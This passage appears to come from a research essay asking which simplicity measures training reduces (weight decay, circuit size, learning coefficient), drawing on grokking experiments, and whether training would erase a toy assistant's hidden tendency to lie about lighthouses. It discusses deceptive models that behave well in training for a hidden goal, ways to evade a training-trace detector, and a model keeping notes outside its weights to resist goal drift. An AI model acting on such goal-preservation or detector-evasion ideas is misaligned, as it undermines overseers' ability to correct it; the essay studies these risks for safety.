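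The gap may be much smaller for well-behaved functions. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when the best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. For a chain of smooth steps, each with d inputs and k derivatives, the guaranteed exponent is (d + 3)/k instead of the ideal d/k. If d is 12 and k is 3, the exponents are 5 and 4, so when the ideal circuit has a million gates, the guarantee is about 32 million. That is much tighter than a trillion, but still far too loose to rule out a four-gate lie.

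Two features of the theorem limit what it implies about rare behaviour. First, the pruned circuit has to match the network only on average over some distribution of inputs. A lie that changes the output by 1 on one input in a million causes a root-mean-square error of 0.001, so a circuit accurate to 0.001 can omit it. Second, R depends on how steep the function is. A sudden jump between outputs needs few gates, but a network can only approximate it with a steep slope, which makes R large. Pressure to reduce R could therefore make the change at the edge of an exception more gradual instead of removing the exception.

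Jacot describes the result as a first step towards proving that training minimizes circuit size. It shows which functions have a small R, but not that gradient descent finds them. Weight decay doesn't reduce R directly, because it acts on the unweighted L2 norm. Jacot's preliminary work suggests that networks learn one sub-circuit at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each, but the proof is still missing.

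### When a small norm means fewer circuits

A simple calculation shows when a preference for a small L2 norm also reduces circuit count. Suppose a circuit produces an output z by multiplying L weights in a row, one per layer:

z = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_L

The sum of the squared weights is smallest when all of them have the same size, |z|^(1/L). The cost of the circuit is then

L · |z|^(2/L)

Now let two copies of the circuit produce z/2 each. Their total cost is

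2 · L · |z/2|^(2/L) = 2^(1−2/L) · L · |z|^(2/L)

Splitting the job therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(1−2/L), which depends only on the depth L. For an output of 8, the costs are:

| Multiplied weights (L) | One circuit | Two copies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 16 | 1.41 |

With one layer of weights, splitting a job equally between two circuits halves the sum of squared weights, which is the quantity weight decay penalises. This is why weight decay spread the output over all three inputs in the earlier three-weight model. With two layers, splitting leaves the sum unchanged. With three or more, splitting increases it, so weight decay concentrates the job in one circuit. In general, splitting a job among k equal copies of a circuit with L layers multiplies the sum by k^(1−2/L), so splitting a three-layer job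 ten ways more than doubles it.

The calculation assumes that the copies have no weights in common. If two three-layer copies share their first weight, only two layers are separate, and splitting does not change the weight penalty. If they share the first two weights and differ only in the last, splitting lowers the penalty by about 21%. The effect of splitting therefore depends on the number of layers in which the circuits are separate. Even in a very deep network, merging two behaviours may not lower the penalty if they rely on the same internal features and differ only in how they use them.

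Favouring a single circuit also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one. In a three-layer circuit, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three weights are 0.01, that product is 0.0001. With a weight decay of 0.1, the decay term is 0.001, so the circuit shrinks unless the loss is changing with the output at a rate above 10. Once one circuit performs the task and the loss is low, plain gradient descent with weight decay will tend to eliminate other small circuits, including any that would perform the task more efficiently.

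### How weight decay divides work among circuits

A theorem from 2023 gives the general rule for circuits that differ in efficiency. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks whose output is a weighted sum of several circuits that all give the same answers on the training data. They write P for the parameter norm a circuit needs to produce a standard amount of output, so a more efficient circuit has a lower P. If κ is the number of layers, producing w times the standard output takes a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. For ordinary L2 weight decay, the cheapest way to divide the output is:

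- if κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuits produce all of it;
- if κ is less than 2, every circuit produces some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

This matches the splitting calculation, with κ in place of L. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of a generalizing one. At κ = 1, the memorizing circuit still produces 20% of the output. Its share falls to 11% at κ = 1.2, the value Varma and colleagues used in a simulation, to about 1.5% at κ = 1.5, and to zero at κ = 2 and above.

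The theorem describes the division with the lowest total loss, which training may not reach. It also doesn't cover what the circuits do on new inputs. If two circuits agreed on the training data and the one that produces lies about lighthouses had the lower weight penalty, weight decay would favour it.

Varma and colleagues used this idea to explain grokking. They argued that a generalizing circuit needs the same norm for any number of training examples, whereas a memorizing circuit needs more norm for each example it stores. On this account, memorizing takes less norm than generalizing only below some critical dataset size. They tested the idea on one-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums.

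To measure memorization by itself, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. The norm these networks needed for a given strength of output rose with the number of examples, while it didn't in networks that had generalized almost completely. The required norm varied a lot between random seeds, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some generalizing ones.

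The team also confirmed a surprising prediction of the theory. They took networks that could already add any two numbers correctly and kept training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, although nothing in the subset contradicted the general rule. They called this "ungrokking". The drop occurred sharply below a critical subset size, and the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on that size. The theory predicts this too, since the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. A mechanism that generalizes well can therefore disappear when further training covers too few of the cases it handles.

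The evidence that circuits share the output is weaker. When the training set is near the critical size, two circuits of similar efficiency might each produce part of the output, which would leave a network partly accurate on new sums. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended partly accurate, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully, so some of the six might also have generalized fully with more training.

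Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay. They suspect that the optimizer's implicit regularization has a similar effect. They also expect language models to be messier than modular addition, which has two clearly separated kinds of solution. Predicting text takes many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these vary widely in efficiency.

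### Whether circuits can be counted

Circuit size has an exact definition, even if nobody can calculate the size for a large network. Counting circuits requires someone to decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins, so circuit count has no exact definition.

Circuits are hard to count even in a one-layer transformer. The generalizing circuit for modular addition uses sines and cosines, so Varma and colleagues could measure its contribution by fitting such waves to the network's outputs. They didn't know how memorizing worked, so they treated everything left over as the memorizing circuit. In some partly generalized networks, the leftover part gave large negative scores to correct answers on the training data, which a memorizing circuit shouldn't do. They think the fit had attributed some of the memorizing to the generalizing circuit. They also mention at least two ways to memorize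 sums, one that gives a + b and b + a the same answer and one that doesn't, so the total could be two circuits or three, depending on how a circuit is defined.

A further problem in larger networks is that a neuron may not correspond to a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022, presents toy models of such neurons. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons.

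Two neurons can carry five concepts in this way. The activity of the two neurons is a point on a plane, and each concept has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. A concept's reading is how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only concept 1 is active, its reading is 1 and no other reading is above 0.31. But if concepts 1 and 3 are active together, both read only 0.19, while concept 2, which is absent, reads 0.62. The scheme works well only when concepts that would interfere rarely occur together. A circuit built from such concepts has no neurons of its own, so counting neurons is a poor way to estimate the number of mechanisms.

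For several years, researchers dealt with superposition mainly by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity down into a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The researcher chooses how many features to allow, so a count based on them depends partly on that choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that training autoencoders may often be unnecessary. Neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and the team traced circuits directly using those neurons.

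In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons were understandable all along. In an essay quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activity taken separately, so a neuron whose poles each have one main job could still have two different jobs.

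Cammarata thinks researchers mistook broad concepts for arbitrary mixtures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how the essay reinterprets a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron appears to detect pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. The article also reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but now estimates from a sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. Thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90% for the newer model.

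According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that some of the essay's examples still look like mixtures.

Even if Cammarata is right, understanding individual neurons wouldn't be enough to count circuits. Nanda also objects that neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Likewise, a lie about lighthouses might involve no lying neuron, only an unusual combination of neurons whose main functions are harmless.

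Counting parts is also ambiguous when one neuron comes to detect several things. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", and calls this recursive generalization. The number of neurons stayed the same, but the number of things the neuron detects rose to three. A preference for fewer neurons could therefore encourage a network to extend an existing mechanism to new cases instead of building another one.

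### Penalizing parts that training never exercises

Whether training has exercised all of a network's mechanisms may matter more for safety than how many it has. Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, has suggested looking for hidden behaviour by recording what every gate in a circuit does during training. A training trace prior favours circuits in which no gate stays constant, or nearly constant, throughout that record. The reasoning is that a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards needs some part that triggers the switch, and in the simplest case that part has the same output on every training example.

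One version gives a circuit a probability proportional to e^(−penalty), with

penalty = Σᵢ [pᵢ^m + (1 − pᵢ)^m]

where pᵢ is the fraction of training inputs on which gate i outputs 1, and m is a constant. With m = 20, a gate that never changes adds 1 to the penalty, a gate that is active on 10% of inputs adds 0.12, and one that is active half the time adds almost nothing.

In the toy assistant that lies about lighthouses, s is always 0 if training contains no lighthouse questions, so the gate that outputs s, the gate for (t AND s) and the NOT gate after it all stay constant. They add 3 to the penalty, which makes the lying circuit about 20 times less likely (about 4.3 bits). This is a modest reduction, but a detector with more constant gates would make it larger.

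The choice of m determines how rarely a useful gate can be active before the prior penalises it heavily. With m = 20, a gate that is active on 1% of inputs adds 0.82, nearly as much as one that never changes, so the prior would discourage a separate mechanism for any uncommon subject. To tolerate a gate that is active once in a million examples, m must be in the millions, and a lie that comes up equally rarely in training would then escape the penalty too.

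A strict preference for small circuits has a similar effect on the lie. If a gate's value never changes in training, replacing the gate with that fixed value shrinks the circuit without changing any training output. So the smallest circuit that fits the data has no constant gates. The trace prior, however, doesn't penalise a large circuit as long as every gate's value changes in training.

A model could evade the prior by moving its computations between gates. One crude way is to add a mirror image of every gate and let the input determine, more or less at random, which half runs the computation. Every gate could then be active half the time. This doubles the size of the circuit, so an added penalty on size would discourage it. A more serious case is a model that works like an interpreter, with general-purpose parts that carry out whatever step comes next. The check for whether to misbehave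 would then run on different gates for different inputs, and no gate would stay constant. Jermyn regards this as a major problem because the shifting takes little extra complexity and could arise simply because an interpreter is useful.

Another objection is that bad behaviour may not need an idle part. A model trained to add only single-digit numbers may apply the same procedure to 10 and 2. An assistant that tells people what they want to hear could likewise use the same parts for a harmless compliment in training and a harmful lie later.

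It is also unclear how to apply such a prior to neural networks. If every training image shows a dog, the simplest logic circuit always gives the same output, and a method that samples whole circuits could find it immediately. Gradient descent starts with thousands of random neurons and has to change them gradually. A penalty on uneven activity could obstruct that process, or push the network towards tangled solutions that satisfy the penalty without being any safer.

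Weight decay might already do much of this, since it shrinks any weights that don't affect the training loss. It needs no record of activity and no extra compute. It also makes some evasions less plausible, since the machinery for moving a check from place to place would itself need weights, and the training loss wouldn't reward a network for building it. This argument fails if the machinery is useful for other reasons, as an interpreter would be, because the gradient would then maintain every weight that the check relies on.

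Weight decay and the trace prior can also treat the same disposition differently, depending on how the network implements it. If the lie depends on a unit that switches on for lighthouse questions, the unit is off throughout training, so weight decay removes it and the trace prior penalizes it. But the network could have a unit that is on for every subject except lighthouses, and give the true answer only when that unit is on. Every honest answer in training would depend on the unit, so the gradient would keep restoring its weights as weight decay shrank them. The trace prior would still penalize the unit because its activation never changes during training.

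## Experiments on small networks: which measure tracks the solution found

On small tasks, researchers can identify the mechanism a trained network uses and track how measures of simplicity change as that mechanism forms. Most of these experiments use grokking on modular arithmetic. A network that has memorized its examples and one that has learned the rule give the same answers on the training examples but very different answers on other inputs, so researchers can easily tell which solution training has reached.

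### Cleanup

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using all the training examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network had memorized its examples by about step 1,400. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

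The trained network treats numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. It turns a and b into angles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network in the main experiment used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), its "key frequencies". With one frequency alone, the closest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, barely below the right answer's, but the five waves peak together only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that removing all the other frequencies from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%, while removing only these five made the network do worse than chance.

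Two measures track the two mechanisms separately during training. The loss with only the key frequencies kept shows how well the general mechanism works. The loss on the training examples with the key frequencies removed shows how far the network still relies on memorization, because it stays low as long as memorized answers are enough.

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. But the training loss computed without the key frequencies rose, so the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with calculated ones. The sum of squared weights also fell during this period, then fell sharply between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as did the test loss. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup. On their account, the general mechanism was already in place, and weight decay was removing the remaining memorizing parts. At these settings, a weight that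 no longer helps lower the loss shrinks to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of cleanup.

Further runs support the role of weight decay. Without it, the networks never grokked and apparently never formed the general mechanism. Weaker decay made them grok later. For addition modulo 53, where there are fewer sums to memorize, a decay of 1 never led to the general solution but a decay of 5 did. That fits the later account by Varma and colleagues, in which memorizing more examples requires a larger norm.

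Other regularizers gave mixed results. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, produced grokking in all three runs at two of the strengths Nanda and colleagues tried, but an L1 penalty never did. They suspect that L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the clock method needs it spread over many.

The same phases appear in networks that learn other kinds of multiplication tables. In one example from *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sum of squared weights peaked at about epoch 2,000, when the network finished memorizing, and the general mechanism finished forming at about epoch 87,000.

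Cleanup doesn't show which measure of simplicity training favours, because several measures fall at the same time. The weight norm drops, the network goes from two mechanisms to one, and DeMoss and colleagues found that description length also falls as networks grok.

### Holding the norm fixed

Testing whether the norm itself matters requires changing it directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first let small networks train freely on addition modulo 59. The norm rose sharply while a network memorized its examples, then fell under weight decay, and the network grokked when the norm reached about 55. This value hardly depended on the amount of training data. With a weight decay of 3, the norm at grokking was about 49 across a tenfold range of step sizes, although the time to grok varied sevenfold.

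*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five networks of the same width. Their typical weight size at grokking averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Results like these suggest that a network's weights have to shrink to some critical norm before it can generalize.

Truong and colleagues tested this by holding the norm fixed. Once a network had memorized its examples, they rescaled all its weights after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple of its natural value at grokking. They used 16 random seeds for each setting. The networks grokked at whatever norm the researchers held them to, but they took longer at higher norms. These are the median numbers of steps:

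| Held norm relative to natural value | Step size 0.001 | Step size 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over most of this range, the time to grok follows an exponential law:

T ∝ e^(αρ)

Here ρ is the held norm divided by the natural norm. An exponent α of about 7.5 fits four versions of the task, from addition modulo 41 to modulo 71, so raising the norm by 10% roughly doubles the delay before grokking. At ρ = 1.3 the delay is shorter than the law predicts. With a step size of 0.001, none of the networks at that norm grokked before step 20,000, so an experiment that ended by then would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking.

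Networks held at their natural norm grokked on roughly the usual schedule, so the rescaling itself doesn't cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its normal path. The effective learning rate doesn't explain the delay either. Raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.3 makes each step rotate the weights about a third less, but grokking takes nineteen times as long. Making the step size eight times larger never cut the time by much more than a factor of three.

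Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low may be no different from using stronger weight decay, but they say that no amount of weight decay reproduces the slow, high-norm states. This second claim is weaker than the rest of their argument because their comparison used only decay strengths of 1 and above. In one of their own free-running settings, with a decay of 0.3, the network grokked at a norm of about 63, as high as the norm at ρ = 1.15.

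In a one-layer transformer with normalization layers, the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent, because rescaling most of the weights did not change the function. Only the last weight matrix, which turns the network's internal state into scores, still had a consistent norm. Holding any single group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the time to grokking. Removing the normalization layers restored the exponential law, with an exponent of about 15. A norm 15% above the natural value then raised the median time to grokking from 6,608 steps to 73,966.

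The law also holds only partly on other tasks. In sparse parity, a network has to discover which few bits in a long string determine the output. The norm at grokking on this task again depended on weight decay and hardly at all on step size, but it changed with the amount of data. Weaker weight decay reproduced the delay at high norms.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports another norm-control experiment, but concludes that the delay depends most directly on spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. Both results could be right if the norm affects how quickly that structure forms. Truong and colleagues saw clock-like structure appear as the norm fell, but they didn't manipulate the structure, so their experiment can't show that one caused the other.

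### Grokking while the norm rises

Several experiments have produced grokking with no weight decay and no fall in the norm. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces the usual need for weight decay to rounding errors. Classifiers normally use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1 and the loss to 0 once that answer's score leads by about 17. Much of the learning signal from that example then disappears, and training can stall before the network finds the general rule. Weight decay helps by keeping the scores small.

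The study replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Small networks then grokked on three common tasks without any regularization, and their norms didn't show the usual rapid fall.

The networks in *When Data Falls Short*, whose norms rose throughout training, used the same modified loss but also learned from a teacher. The teacher was a network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus, and each student trained to match its probabilities as well as the correct answers. Without a teacher, networks trained with no weight decay didn't grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that a general solution doesn't require a falling norm, but it is weak evidence about what networks learn without a teacher, because the teacher had already found the solution.

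*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews further cases, including a network that learned modular addition without weight decay while its norm grew. It concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

Weight decay may still help a network keep a general solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalized without weight decay and later stopped doing so, while its norm kept rising. With a weight decay of only 0.01, accuracy on new data stayed high.

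*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* provides some of the clearest evidence that a penalty can determine the solution. In one experiment, the model had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 weighted sums of the list. With a small L1 penalty, gradient descent soon fitted the 30 sums but recovered the list much later. The delay was proportional to 1/(step size × penalty strength), and the paper proves a similar rule for a broad class of penalties.

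With an L2 penalty, the model never recovered the list. When training started from large weights, the error dropped abruptly as the norm shrank, which looks like grokking. But the result was still wrong, because the L2 penalty favours spreading the values over many entries, as it did in the earlier three-weight model. In a similar experiment, penalizing the nuclear norm recovered a 10-by-10 table of rank 2 from 70 of its entries.

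On addition modulo 97, by contrast, L1, L2 and nuclear-norm penalties all led to grokking. So Nanda and colleagues may have failed to get grokking with L1 because of their transformer or the penalty strengths they tried (1, 10 and 100), rather than because of L1 itself.

The norm can therefore determine when a network groks without determining which solution it learns. Truong and colleagues' networks learned the same addition rule at norms that differed by about 50%. In the list experiment, the L2 norm fell while the model approached a wrong answer.

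Flatness doesn't explain grokking well either. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with weight decay, with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) or with neither:

| Training | Runs that grokked | Accuracy on unseen sums | Top Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 |
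| SAM with radius 0.05 | 0 of 5 | 35% | 0.00016 |

SAM found much flatter solutions than weight decay did, but it never found the general rule, and the same was true at four other radii. The eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of flatness here, because curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident, and networks without weight decay can become extremely confident. But with a radius of 0.05, the SAM networks were also flatter on average by a measure of relative flatness. In this task, a preference for flat solutions was not enough to produce grokking.

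### When more than one rule fits

Modular addition has only one natural general solution, so these experiments mostly compare a rule with memorization. An honest assistant and one that lies about a single subject both follow a general rule, so tasks that allow two rules are a closer comparison for misaligned tendencies.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore fit the data by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. To see which rule a network had learned, they tested it on strings such as "))((()", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

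All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on the test strings. Weight decay made the outcomes more consistent, favouring counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. Which rule counts as simpler therefore seems to depend on the architecture.

Some networks followed neither rule on the test strings and classified them by the first bracket alone. They didn't do this on familiar strings, where it would have given the wrong answer for half the negative examples. These networks all had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues think the behaviour was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a similar stage.

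### Two multiplication tables

Wilson Wu and colleagues compared several measures of simplicity on a task with two possible rules. They used groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements and meets a few conditions, such as every element having an inverse. A group's multiplication table lists the result of every combination.

A small pair of groups shows the design. Let each element be a pair (h, k), where h is an hour on a three-hour clock and k is a switch that is 0 or 1. In the first group, combining two elements adds the hours and adds the switches:

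(h₁, k₁) · (h₂, k₂) = (h₁ + h₂, k₁ + k₂)

The hours go back to 0 after 2, and the switches go back to 0 after 1. The second group is the same, except that when k₁ = 1 it subtracts h₂ instead of adding it. The tables agree on 24 of the 36 products. An example where they disagree is (1, 1) · (1, 0), which is (2, 1) in the first group and (0, 1) in the second. Training data limited to the 24 shared products contains no evidence about which table is right.

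In the largest experiment, both groups had 24 elements. One was S₄, the group of all rearrangements of four objects. The other, A₄ × Z₂, combines the 12 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps with an independent switch. The groups' multiplication tables agree on 336 of 576 products. Wu and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, each with about 4,000 weights and a different random start, on these shared products. About 93% learned neither table, 6.5% learned the table for S₄ and 0.5% learned the one for A₄ × Z₂.

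Networks that learned S₄ tended to have a lower norm, a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) and a lower training loss than those that learned A₄ × Z₂. This fits the idea that training favours simple solutions, but it doesn't show which measure of simplicity matters. The final loss was strongly correlated with the LLC and moderately correlated with the norm. In the trade-off formula from singular learning theory, a lower loss and a lower LLC both make a solution more probable, so either could explain why S₄ was more common.

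A low LLC also didn't guarantee that a network had learned one of the tables, since many networks with a low LLC and a low loss had learned neither. These networks may have found other simple functions that nobody has identified.

The LLC did track learning over time. With a larger pair of groups, S₅ and A₅ × Z₂, it dropped sharply whenever a network learned either group's table. In networks learning S₅ alone, it followed the gap between training and test accuracy better than the other measures the team tried. Edmund Lau, who helped introduce the LLC, has reportedly trained networks that grok with a very large norm but a small LLC. A full study of such networks could help separate the norm from the LLC.

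Which table the networks preferred also varied with the groups. Of 100 networks trained on the products that S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ share, about four learned the table for S₅ and six the table for A₅ × Z₂, too few to show a preference. With a pair of 96-element groups, networks learned only the table in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues found no property of the groups themselves that consistently predicted the result.

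Generalization was much more reliable within the products that S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ share. Networks trained on a random 60% of these products always got the rest right. Good results on held-out shared products were therefore no sign that a network had learned either group's full table.

### Losing a rule without making a training error

Networks that learned one of the tables seemed to settle on it fairly early. Wu and colleagues made small random changes to the weights at various points in training, then continued training. Changes made after a certain point no longer affected which table a network learned, even though its answers on the other products didn't yet show which one it would learn.

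The team then asked whether every network that has learned a table is this stable. They trained networks on a random sample of the whole S₅ table, which has 14,400 products, until the networks had learned all of it. They then continued training on only the 7,920 products that S₅ shares with A₅ × Z₂, so the other 6,480 no longer affected the loss. The networks already answered all the shared products correctly, so fitting them required no change.

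About 7% of the networks partly lost the S₅ rule. They began making mistakes on products outside the shared set but stayed perfectly accurate on the shared products. A few later recovered the full table. In the cases the team checked, the recovered networks generally had different weights from before, though many neurons had kept their roles. Among networks that had first learned A₅ × Z₂, about 8% partly lost that rule.

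Two networks can compute the same function on every input and still respond differently to further training, because their weights differ. The training loss doesn't indicate that this change is coming. But a network that partly loses one table has not necessarily learned the other, and the result doesn't show that these networks were moving towards a simpler rule.

The cause is uncertain. Each step used all the training examples, so noise from random batches can't be the cause. Weight decay is more likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The result resembles the "ungrokking" that Varma and colleagues found, except that the networks here still trained on 55% of the table and most of them kept the rule. They probably kept it because the shared products rely on the same mechanism as the others, so the loss kept that mechanism in place.

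### What carries over to large models

The transplant result shows by example that constant training accuracy doesn't guarantee constant behaviour off-distribution. That lesson applies to networks of any size, but the 7–8% rate is specific to the groups, network and training settings used. Nobody has a comparable figure for language models.

Cleanup is less likely to carry over to pretraining, because it depends on repeating a limited set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers with fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, without grokking. When they limited training to 700 examples, grokking appeared. Language models train on much of their pretraining data only once or a few times. Their usual weight decay of about 0.1 is also a tenth of the value in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, which makes any cleanup slower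 at the same step size.

The exponential delay law applies even more narrowly. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, normalization layers broke the link between total norm and timing, and large transformers have these layers. A falling total norm in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model is about to replace one solution with another.

Nanda and colleagues' measures of progress also required a complete understanding of the final mechanism, which nobody has for a language model.

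Fine-tuning resembles these experiments more than pretraining does. Wu and colleagues point out that safety training uses far less data than pretraining, so it may leave more of a model's behaviour undetermined. Like the transplanted networks, a fine-tuned model has already learned rules and is then trained on data that covers only some of the cases where those rules apply.

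## What each measure predicts for a small misaligned tendency

The LessWrong user alexrjl has argued that training will change a model's goals over time, whether they are good or bad. The argument starts with a model that behaves well in training only because this will later help it pursue some other goal. Almost any long-term goal would give such a model the same reason to behave well, so its training behaviour doesn't determine which goal it has. Weight decay keeps simplifying the network after the loss has levelled off, so the goal should drift towards a stand-in that the network can represent more simply. Weight decay could also replace a well-meaning model's goal with a crude approximation.

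If the argument is right, a model that can deceive its overseers but can't protect its goal from training will lose that goal if it waits. It might do better to bargain with people early and help them oversee it. A model that can keep notes outside its weights might be able to limit how far its goal drifts.

### Does a goal drift towards something simpler?

The claim that weight decay keeps simplifying a network is well supported in small networks, where the cleanup phase of grokking inspired it. But weight decay directly reduces only the size of the weights, which is one of several measures of simplicity, and it may do so too slowly to matter.

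Different goals can produce the same training behaviour and so the same loss, but a goal can still affect training. Suppose a model wants paperclips, and reasons before each answer that it should behave well for now so that it can make paperclips later. Its good behaviour then depends on the weights that represent the paperclip goal. If weight decay shrank those weights and nothing took their place, the loss would rise and the gradient would restore them. The goal can drift from paperclips to staples only if there is a path between the two along which the loss stays low. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) lists the existence of such paths as an untested assumption behind arguments of this kind.

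Reinforcement learning may also preserve a goal. If a model earns its rewards by pursuing apples, each update strengthens the reasoning that led to the reward, including the desire for apples. Pursuing other goals might earn as much reward, but the model never acts on them, so the updates don't strengthen them.

It is also unclear which goal is simpler. A pretrained model already has concepts of paperclips and staples, so either goal may need only a pointer to an existing concept. Replacing the hidden goal with a goal of behaving well for its own sake could simplify the model more. That would shorten the model's chain of reasoning, which should reduce circuit size. But it might not shorten the description, because a model that can plan can derive a reason to behave well from almost any long-term goal, whereas a separate goal of behaving well has to be stored.

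### Values that broaden or narrow

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, describes a different outcome in *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism, which absorbs many separate moral intuitions into a concern for welfare. An AI that values both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. The process can also be benign. For example, obedience and human morality might merge into a wish to do what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions.

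Ngo thinks simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Gradient descent is somewhat conservative because it changes the weights a little at a time.

The competition could also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources but trains only in settings where money is the only resource. "Acquire money" then earns as much reward as "acquire resources", and may replace it if the narrower value is simpler to represent. Ngo suggests that a network might do this by pruning unused circuits. Such pruning could push a deceptive model back towards alignment, since a hidden goal that rarely affects its actions would be an unnecessary complication.

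Ngo agrees that value systematization is very speculative. A critic in the comments objects that people systematize their values through deliberate moral reasoning, which is nothing like gradient descent. The critic adds that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing W instead. Ngo replies that separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, so a capable agent would have a reason to systematize them. Ngo also accepts that a simple value may require more complicated strategies, so the network as a whole might not become simpler.

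So an appeal to simplicity can support the prediction that training will replace the tendency, broaden it or narrow it. To get a definite prediction, we need to know which measure of simplicity the training reduces and how the network stores the tendency. In models with only a few weights, we can calculate the answer in particular cases.

### A dormant tendency with its own weights

Suppose an assistant's tendency to lie about lighthouses depends on weights that nothing else uses, and that no training example activates them. The gradient of the loss for these weights is zero, so weight decay is the only thing that changes them. Each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. After t steps, a weight that started at w₀ is

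w(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t · w₀ ≈ w₀ · e^(−ηλt)

Its half-life is therefore ln 2/(ηλ) steps. This is about 23,000 steps with plausible pretraining settings (η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1) and about 7 million steps with common fine-tuning settings (η = 0.00001, λ = 0.01).

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give a useful way to think about this. They show that the weights AdamW produces are a running average of past updates, in which old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps. A dormant weight gets no new updates, so it only fades. When the step size changes during training, the fading depends on its total over the whole run:

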